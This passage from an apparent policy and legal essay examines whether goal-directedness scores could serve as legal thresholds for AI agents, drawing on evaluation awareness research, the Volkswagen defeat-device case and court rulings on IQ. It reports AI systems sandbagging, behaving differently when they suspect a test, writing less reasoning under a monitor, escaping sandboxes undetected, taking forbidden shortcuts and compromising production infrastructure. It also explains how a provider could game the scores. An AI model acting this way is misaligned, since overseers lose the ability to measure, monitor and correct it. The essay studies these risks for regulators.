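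### A trial between laboratories

Chemists test a new method by sending identical samples to several laboratories and comparing the results. A standards body could do the same with agents. For a persistence test, eight laboratories and twelve agents would be a reasonable start:

1. Choose agents that include several near the proposed cut-off, since agreement about extreme cases proves little. Add two simple scripts with known behavior, for example one that always quits after three failures. Submit one agent twice under different names.
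2. Write down the pass mark in advance, for instance that any two laboratories must put an agent on the same side of the cut-off in 95 percent of comparisons.
3. In the first round, give every laboratory the same tasks, scaffold and settings, and the same saved copy of each model. Any disagreement then comes from chance, hardware or the way staff ran the test.
4. In the second round, give the laboratories only the written protocol and let them build the tasks and scaffold themselves. Any extra disagreement shows what the protocol failed to specify.
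5. Have the laboratories exchange logs and score one another's runs. If they score the same log differently, the scoring rules need work.

For GD, each laboratory would also have to measure the agents' abilities separately. For FIT, several raters would have to score every log. For MEG, the laboratories would search the same logs for unknown goals, which would show how much the score depends on how long each laboratory searches.

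The analysis would separate two kinds of difference between laboratories. If one laboratory scores every agent four points too high, the standards body can correct for it, as a technician recalibrates a breathalyzer. No single correction will work if the laboratory scores some agents too high and others too low. Hardy and colleagues' method already separates these effects for scaffolds, and a statistician could adapt it by treating each laboratory as another test condition.

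At 320 runs per agent, each round would take 30,720 runs. The two rounds would take 61,440, close to the 60,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues collected for a single paper, so cost is not a good reason to skip the trial.

If the laboratories agreed in the first round, using identical test packages, but not in the second, a legislature could still use the score by requiring one official package, much as NHTSA approves particular models of breath machine. The package's maintainer would have to replace it as agents improved, and run the old and new versions on the same agents to see which ones changed legal status. If the laboratories disagreed even with identical packages, better wording would not help, and the regulator would have to treat every score near the cut-off as undecided.

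## Can a provider or a model manipulate the score?

The laboratories in such a trial would all be trying to get the right score, but a provider that faces expensive duties above a cut-off would prefer a low one. The provider also controls much of what the examiners see.

A provider can lower its agent's score without manipulating it by retraining the agent to give up sooner in all circumstances. The agent is then less persistent, as the law intended. A lower test score is a problem when the system that customers use stays the same.

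### Three ways to get a misleading score

A provider can tune the system or its prompt for the test. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train directly for an easily computed metric. They were worried about developers who want more goal-directed systems, but training can also lower a score. Tuning can also happen by accident. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored as safer on safety tests after researchers trained them on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models did not mention that they might be in a test. A statutory test would lead people to write many real documents about how it works, and later models would probably learn from them.

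The tested configuration can also differ from the one on sale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Switching off safeguards helps examiners find the worst a model could do, but a goal-directedness score from that version might not describe the product. A provider could also exploit this difference without retraining the model. The scaffold strongly affects persistence, so an agent submitted with a bare scaffold and sold with a good one could look far less persistent in testing than it is in use.

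Finally, the model may behave differently because it recognizes a test, even if the provider didn't plan this. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic (eager to please) also seemed to get better at spotting signs of an evaluation. A provider could therefore make its model more alert to tests while trying only to make it more agreeable.

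### How each measure responds

GD depends on performance in the whole task and on an ability estimate from separate subtasks, so a model can change the score by performing differently in either. The table continues the earlier block example, in which random towers averaged 15.0 cm.

| Results in the test | Whole task | Ability estimate | GD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17.1 cm | 18.0 cm | 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70 |
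| Weak on the subtasks | 17.1 cm | 17.5 cm | 2.1 / 2.5 = 0.84 |
| Weak on the whole task | 16.5 cm | 18.0 cm | 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.50 |
| Weak on both | 16.5 cm | 17.1 cm | 1.5 / 2.1 = 0.71 |

Weak subtask results raise the score, and weak results on the whole task lower it. A provider trying to stay under a cut-off of 0.60 would want the result in the third row. That result is also the hardest to catch, because a model that holds back only on the whole task looks exactly like one with low goal-directedness. Examiners can more easily notice a model holding back on the subtasks, because GD rises above 1 if the ability estimate drops below 17.1 cm while the towers stay at that height.

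In the last row, GD hardly changes, but the model seems less capable than it is. If a law set separate cut-offs for GD and capability, the model could wrongly fall below the capability cut-off. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a capability test sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists it among the ways a model that detects a test can appear less dangerous.

The choice of outcomes leaves similar room to manipulate MEG. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses among four suppliers and always orders from the one its provider owns, wherever that supplier appears in the list. All four deliver on time. If the examiners record only on-time delivery, the agent scores zero, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for anything a system can't influence. If they record whether the provider's own supplier got the order, the agent scores the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39 per order.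 A provider that helped write the list of outcomes could reasonably argue for on-time delivery, since that is what customers care about. The unknown-goal version of MEG would not detect the preference either.

A single sentence in the prompt can lower an agent's persistence score. An agent that normally retries a failed login six times will probably stop after the first failure if its instructions tell it to, and its score will drop. But its training, tools and abilities haven't changed, and it may go back to six attempts as soon as a customer deletes the sentence. The lower score is a fair description of the product if customers can't remove the instruction, but if they can, examiners should also test the agent without it.

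Chiappetta and Mahari's FIT has a weakness because raters judge a system partly from its explanations. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. An agent that did this during a FIT assessment would give raters less evidence of foresight or coherence, even if it planned just as carefully.

### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of runs. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American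 models within a few months.

The 96 percent figure shows how often the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. Models also raise this possibility when nobody is testing them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that the open model Qwen3.5-27B voiced a suspicion of being evaluated in 9.5 percent of a sample of real user conversations. The rate was 14.0 percent on one set of harmful requests written as a safety test, and 7.5 percent on another. Some of the real users may have been testing the model, but a suspicion that is about as common in ordinary use as in tests wouldn't necessarily distort a score.

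A model's silence about being tested doesn't show that it is unaware, either. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 percent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent with Opus 4.6. An examiner who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

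To see whether internal evidence could fill this gap, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's activations reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports that six measures of awareness in open models barely correlate with one another. A regulator therefore can't use a single awareness figure to correct a goal-directedness score.

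### Whether suspicion changes behavior

A model can recognize every test and still act as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), calls this evaluation invariance. It matters more to a regulator than awareness does. The post objects that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's own review linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

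Measuring the effect requires varying the model's evaluation awareness while keeping the task the same. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered a model's activations to increase this awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) instead added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and counted how often two Claude models took a forbidden shortcut.

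| Model | Measured behavior | Without the change | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Self-preservation score | 56.7% | 39.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Runs with a shortcut | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Runs with a shortcut | 34% | 7% |

If a rule set the cut-off at 20 percent, that one line would have moved Fable 5.2 across it. The post calls its results tentative, and they come from a single environment built to tempt the model. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. In the Nemotron experiment, the opposite intervention, suppressing test awareness, barely changed the score, possibly because the model rarely mentioned being tested anyway.

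Other results on how evaluation awareness affects behavior vary. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness had only a limited effect on the answers of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The paper also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

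So far, models that changed their behavior when they suspected a test have mostly behaved better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction at OpenAI, where all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect on its success rate. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted that rate in opposite directions.

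This finding is probably the most relevant to goal-directedness. An agent that thinks it is being tested for diligence may keep trying longer, while one that thinks it is being tested for restraint may stop at the first obstacle. Repeated, obviously staged failures in a persistence test encourage an agent to guess what is being tested.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

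None of these experiments measured GD, MEG or FIT, so the size of the effect on those scores is unknown. The direction of the effect also varies, so a regulator couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Car regulators have already dealt with products that behaved differently during tests. American rules limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit, and officials checked compliance by running cars through fixed driving cycles in a laboratory. The rules also banned "defeat devices", design features that made the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. The ban had exceptions, such as for features that protected the engine from damage. When applying for approval, manufacturers had to disclose any feature that adjusted the controls.

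Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the laboratory test and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way generally stayed within the limit, so ordinary road conditions couldn't explain the gap.

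The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it gave a proper explanation. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in the United States and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, and declined to describe them in advance. The European Union had already been preparing road tests and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. It let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, later reduced to 1.43 times. A law on AI agents could likewise allow a limited difference between an agent's behavior in tests and in use.

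Checking an agent in use would be harder than checking a car. Examiners can measure a car's nitrogen oxides on the road as well as in the laboratory, but they can't compute GD or MEG from a customer's logs alone. They can count how often an agent tries again after a failure, so persistence is the easiest of the three measures to check in use.

### Remedies and the cost of secrecy

Keeping tasks secret makes it harder to tune a system for the test, but they don't stay secret forever. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to public tests leak onto the web, and describes cases in which the model recognized the test and obtained its answers. A regulator would therefore have to keep replacing its tasks. Secrecy also does little to stop a model from recognizing a test, because even an unfamiliar task can look like an exam.

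If the test tasks are secret, outsiders can't reproduce the score. A provider needs some way to tell beforehand that its system is nearing the cut-off, and a second laboratory to repeat the test if it disputes the result. The regulator could publish the rule for generating tasks along with a large practice set, keep a second set secret, and give an accredited second laboratory access to the secret set for appeals. Once it retired the secret tasks, it could publish them for anyone to check.

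Having both sets would also help detect tuning. If each set is large and varied and a laboratory does 320 runs on each, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points. A system that looks much less persistent on the practice tasks than on the secret ones has probably been tuned for the practice tasks. A provider could still train on the published rule, but if the rule covers most of the agent's real work, that training comes close to changing the agent itself.

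Independent testing deals best with special configurations, since an outside laboratory can buy the product as a customer would. But it is dependable only if it is compulsory. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released that model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Outsiders who see only the finished product also can't tell how the provider trained it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues for giving evaluators lasting, deep access inside the companies, partly so they can verify what training encouraged. The proposal is about models that subvert their developers, but the same access would let evaluators look for training aimed at a legal test.

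The most direct check on a model that recognizes tests is to sample its behavior in real use. Suppose an agent persists in 60 percent of test runs but in 75 percent of comparable real jobs. About 150 independent runs in each setting would reveal the difference four times out of five. The jobs have to be comparable because customers may give an agent harder work than the examiners did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code to compare the same tasks in real and test environments. A test may still be representative if the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same suspicion will arise in real use, but not if the suspicion comes from the test environment.

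Logs of an agent's actions can miss things too. AISI asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a system can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Customers' privacy also limits how much a regulator can read, so sampling would probably have to rely on consenting customers or on tasks that examiners submit through ordinary accounts.

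Penalties for test-specific behavior work when someone chose that behavior, as Volkswagen's engineers did. A language model can learn it in training without anyone programming it, so a ban on designing such a feature might not apply. A statute could instead require providers to disclose every known difference between the tested system and the one on sale, and to correct or explain any gap above a set size, whatever caused it. It could reserve the heaviest penalties for providers that created the gap deliberately or hid it.

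## Can courts and regulators interpret the score?

Suppose a laboratory tests an invoice-paying agent properly, nobody manipulates the result, and the agent gets a GD of 0.95. A judge can conclude that the agent used nearly all of its relevant ability on the test tasks. The judge still doesn't know whether the agent pays the right people, respects its spending limit or stops when told to.

### What a high score proves

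GD measures how fully a system pursues the goal in its prompt, whatever that goal is. An agent that pays a company's suppliers and one that empties a stolen account for a fraudster could both score 0.95. The unknown-goal version of MEG can indicate which goal best fits the behavior, but a person still has to decide whether that goal is harmful.

A high score may simply mean that a product works well. Gervais and Nay treat their server-building agent's steadiness across fifty trials as a sign of purpose, but a customer would just see a reliable agent. The task harmed no one and included no instruction to stop, so the trials can't show whether the same persistence would ever become harmful.

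Low scores are ambiguous too, because goals from a model's training, such as avoiding harm, can compete with the goal in the prompt. An agent that refuses to make a fraudulent transfer would get a lower GD on that task than one that complies, because it achieves none of the performance it is capable of.

### Whether scores predict harm

None of the papers that introduced MEG, GD and FIT compared scores with incidents or harm after release. Everitt and colleagues left "predictive power" to a larger study, and the MEG experiments used a small grid in which no one could be harmed. A regulator therefore cannot conclude from these papers that a system with a GD of 0.9 is more likely to cause harm than one with a GD of 0.6.

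Persistence can contribute to harm. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) recounts a case in which agents received tasks that their configuration made impossible. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem, and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. But one incident can't establish how often persistence leads to harm, because many equally persistent agents may have met an impossible task and asked for help.

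The paper also explains that impossible tasks make good tests because they have no valid solution, so an agent that reports success must have taken a shortcut nobody intended. An examiner who counted these shortcuts would be measuring something closer to harm than one who counted the agent's attempts.

Everitt and colleagues argue that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for some kinds of harm, but a prerequisite can be a poor predictor. Going to a bank is a prerequisite for robbing it, for example, but customers go there too. A prerequisite is more useful for identifying systems that can't cause those harms, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that low MEG scores are not dependable enough for that.

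A regulator could test whether scores predict harm by scoring agents before release, then comparing incident rates between high and low scorers with similar tools, tasks and capability. Suppose low scorers cause an incident in 1 of every 10,000 jobs and high scorers in 2 of every 10,000. A study would need about 235,000 independent jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Large providers could supply that many, but the jobs should come from many different systems, or the results would mostly reflect how a few agents behave.

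### Scientific evidence in American courts

Before an expert can present a score to an American jury, the judge has to allow it. The older test for admitting scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court held that a method must have gained general acceptance in its field. The court excluded an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Like a goal-directedness score, the lie detector produced a measurement from which the court would have had to infer something nobody could observe directly.

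In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in federal courts with a broader inquiry into whether the method is reliable. Most states now take a similar approach, though some, including New York and California, still rely on general acceptance for new scientific methods. Judges use the *Daubert* factors as a guide, and a method need not satisfy all of them.

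| *Daubert* factor | MEG | GD | Persistence tests | FIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, in small grids | Yes, on eight models | Yes, on several kinds of task | Not across domains |
| Publication and peer review | Conference paper | Public paper and code | Varies by test | Workshop position paper |
| Known error rate | None for real agents | Sampling error only | Sampling error only | None |
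| Standards for carrying it out | No official protocol | No official protocol | No official protocol | Scoring scale, but no rater protocol |
| General acceptance | No | No | No | No |

The most serious weakness is the lack of error rates. Everitt and colleagues report 95 percent confidence intervals, but these cover only chance variation across a limited number of runs. A court would also want to know how often the method misclassifies a weakly goal-directed system as strongly goal-directed. Nobody can count those mistakes without an independent way to tell the two kinds of system apart.

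Publication matters under *Daubert* because it gives other experts a chance to find flaws. Experts have had that chance with MEG and have criticized it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* disputes MEG's objectivity, and the GD paper lists MEG among approaches that ignore differences in capability. Opposing counsel would quote both papers to argue that MEG lacks general acceptance. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, has had less scrutiny, since Stanford lists it as a white paper published in May 2026.

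Lassiter and Bent describe FIT's levels as governance thresholds in their compendium of measures. A judge should not treat that description as evidence that FIT is accepted, because no statute uses the levels, and Chiappetta and Mahari, who proposed FIT, say it still needs validation.

*Daubert* also requires evidence to fit the question in dispute. In the Supreme Court's example, evidence about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether a full moon made someone behave irrationally, unless there is good evidence of such a link. Similarly, a persistence score might help to show that a company should have expected its agent to keep retrying a failed login, but not that the agent had permission to log in.

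A judge applying *Frye* would probably exclude all of these scores today. Under *Daubert*, a judge might let an expert make a narrow claim, such as that an agent kept trying after a failed login in 210 of 300 runs under stated conditions. The jury could understand that figure without accepting any theory of goal-directedness.

### From evidence to statute

When a judge admits a score, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own, the jury can reject the result, and a mistake affects only that case. But a statute settles the score's meaning in advance for every company it covers. Judges don't apply *Daubert* to legislatures, and American courts generally uphold business regulation that has any rational basis. A defendant may then be able to argue only that the particular test went wrong, as with California's alcohol limit.

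A statutory score can therefore face the least scrutiny where its errors do the most damage. Courts can check the score more closely if an agency sets it by regulation, because they can strike down a rule that the agency can't reasonably explain. The agency would have to publish its evidence that the score tracks the risk the rule is meant to reduce.

Legal certainty, a general principle of European Union law, requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations in advance. A duty that applied to "highly goal-directed systems" without an official test for them would be hard to reconcile with this principle. A published test procedure and cut-off would fit it better, provided companies could estimate their scores before release.

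Proportionality requires a legal measure to suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and impose burdens that are reasonable given its benefits. A goal-directedness threshold would be hard to defend as suitable without evidence that scores predict harm, and hard to defend as necessary if restricting an agent's permissions protected the public equally well with less burden. Whether the burden is reasonable depends on what the threshold triggers, since a week of extra testing is much easier to justify than a ban.

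EU courts usually give lawmakers wide discretion on technical questions and annul only measures that are manifestly inappropriate, so a threshold based on a weak score might survive a challenge. Lawmakers could still reduce the unfairness by letting companies rebut the result, as the AI Act does for its training computation threshold.

### IQ scores and the death penalty

American courts have argued for more than twenty years about IQ, another number that stands for a disputed trait. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but it left the definition largely to the states. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, significant problems with everyday skills (known as adaptive deficits), and signs of both before age 18.

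Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average. Justice Alito explains in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) that there is no such thing as a "real" IQ. Psychologists define a person's true IQ as the average score they would get over many repeated tests. This lets them calculate the error in a single score without agreeing on what intelligence is. Researchers could define a true goal-directedness score for a fixed test in the same way.

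The standard error of measurement, or SEM, estimates the error in a single score. The true score should lie within one SEM of the measured score about 68 percent of the time and within two SEMs about 95 percent of the time. A score of 72 with an SEM of 3 gives a range of 69 to 75 at 68 percent confidence and 66 to 78 at 95 percent.

Freddie Lee Hall, a Florida prisoner, had seven valid IQ scores between 71 and 80. Florida's courts refused to consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. In *Hall v. Florida*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) ruled five to four that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, such as school records or testimony from relatives. *Eighth Amendment Leading Case*, a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, explains that professionals read an IQ score as a range instead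 of a fixed number. Florida could keep the cutoff of 70 in its statute, but its courts had to allow for measurement error when they applied it.

Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had disregarded the lower end of the range, partly because Moore may have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. The Supreme Court held that such doubts could not narrow the range. A regulator who suspects an agent of underperforming on purpose could adopt the same rule, so that the suspicion would justify more tests but not treating the score as higher than it was.

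Neither decision explained how to combine several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, convicted of murder in Alabama, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, all above the limit. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered evidence about his schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took up *Hamm v. Smith* to consider how courts may weigh the cumulative effect of several IQ scores, but dismissed the case on May 21, 2026 without answering. *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the dismissal in effect saved Smith from execution.

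The justices' separate opinions show why the question is hard. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that all the parties agreed that no single method was required, and that none of the experts at the hearing had combined the scores by formula. Justice Alito would have sent the case back for a new analysis by any sound method, such as a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. He warned that without clear rules, these cases become battles of experts.

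A simplified calculation shows how much the method matters. Smith's scores average 74.6. Suppose each test had an SEM of 3. If the errors were independent, the SEM of the average would be

3 / √5 = 1.3

and the 95 percent range would run from 72.0 to 77.2, safely above 70. If the same flaw affected all five tests equally, averaging would not reduce the error. The range would then run from 68.7 to 80.5, and the courts would have to consider other evidence.

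Experts disagree about whether the scores are likely to be too high or too low. Alito cited research suggesting that higher scores are more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness and poor effort pull scores down. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that when several scores cluster far below 100, the true score may be even lower.

Regulators would face the same problem with an agent that scored 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.83 under five reasonable prompts. With a cut-off at 0.75, the agent is exempt if the law uses the median and covered if it uses the highest score. The highest score makes sense if lawmakers fear what an agent might do under the worst prompt, while the median better describes ordinary use. Lawmakers should specify in the statute which one applies before anyone runs the test.

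The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* confirms that the question about multiple scores remains open. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Texas prisoner Victor Saldaño. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he would probably be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible for the death penalty.

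IQ is much better established than any measure of goal-directedness. Psychologists have used it for about a century, its tests have published error ranges, and diagnostic manuals explain how to interpret scores alongside other evidence. Even so, the Supreme Court refused to let a score near the cut-off decide a death-penalty case alone. The stakes in such cases are far higher than in AI regulation, so a legislature doesn't need to copy every safeguard. But if IQ scores need a margin of error and room for other evidence, goal-directedness scores do too.

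### What a cut-off does to 100 systems

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the systems it flags. If 10 of 100 systems warrant extra legal duties and a test classifies 80 percent of each group correctly, it will flag 8 of those 10 systems and 18 of the other 90, so 18 of its 26 flags will be wrong.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrants extra duties | 8 | 2 | 10 |
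| Does not | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 systems the test flags, only 8, or 31 percent, warrant the duties. The test makes mistakes at the same rate on systems that warrant the duties and systems that don't, but there are nine times as many that don't. If only 1 system in 100 warranted the duties, about 4 percent of the flags would be correct. If 50 in 100 did, 80 percent would be correct.

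If the law banned every flagged system, it would take 18 acceptable products off the market and leave 2 of the 10 problem systems on sale. If a flag only triggered a review, officials would examine 26 systems instead of 100, including 8 of the 10 problem systems. Providers of the other 18 would lose some time and money but could keep selling them.

If the review is right 90 percent of the time about both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, about 9 systems would end up with extra duties on average, and about 7 of those systems would warrant them. To achieve this, the reviewers would need evidence that the first test didn't use, such as the agent's permissions, its incident record and what it does when told to stop. If they reread the same logs and assumed the same goal, they would probably repeat the first test's mistakes.

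A test that catches 8 of the 10 problem systems would also have to clear about 99 percent of the other 90 for 90 percent of bans to be correct. Nobody knows whether any measure of goal-directedness reaches even 80 percent. To find out, researchers would first have to agree on how to decide which systems warrant the duties.

### Who should choose the cut-off

A lower cut-off catches more problem systems but flags more harmless ones, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a review costs $200,000, withdrawing a product costs $4 million, and either step prevents $5 million of harm if the system really is a problem. Each step is worth taking only if the chance of a problem exceeds

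cost of the step / harm prevented

A review is justified if a system has at least a 4 percent chance of being a problem, and a withdrawal if the chance is at least 80 percent. In the example of 100 systems, a flagged system has a 31 percent chance, which justifies a review but not a withdrawal. A cleared system has a 2.7 percent chance, which is too low to justify either.

Researchers can estimate error rates, but they have no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable or who should pay to prevent it. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar distinction in a dissent in *Moore*, arguing that clinicians should set clinical standards and judges should determine what the Constitution requires. For AI, a testing body could publish the expected misses and false alarms at several cut-offs. Elected lawmakers could then specify the harm they want to prevent, the duty to impose, and the balance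 between the two kinds of error.

An agency could turn those decisions into a number after public consultation and revise it as the evidence improves. EU treaties already reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature but allow the Commission to amend details, and the AI Act gives the Commission this power over the training-compute threshold. AI providers and the people who sell or design the tests should give evidence, but they have too much at stake to choose the number.

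The agency would also have to choose between a fixed cut-off and a relative one. If scores keep rising with newer models, as Nay reported for Anthropic's, a fixed cut-off could soon cover almost every new product. A relative cut-off, such as the top tenth of systems, would always cover the same share, even if they all became safer or more dangerous. IQ scores are relative in this way, since they compare people with the rest of the population. A fixed cut-off is better for a duty based on danger, as long as the agency regularly checks that the number still corresponds to the same risk.

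A single cut-off may not suit every use, so an agency could reasonably choose a lower one for agents that move money than for agents that manage calendars. It could also follow *Hall* and publish a margin of error with each cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.75 and the margin 0.05, a provider whose agent scored between 0.70 and 0.80 could present other evidence before any duty took effect.
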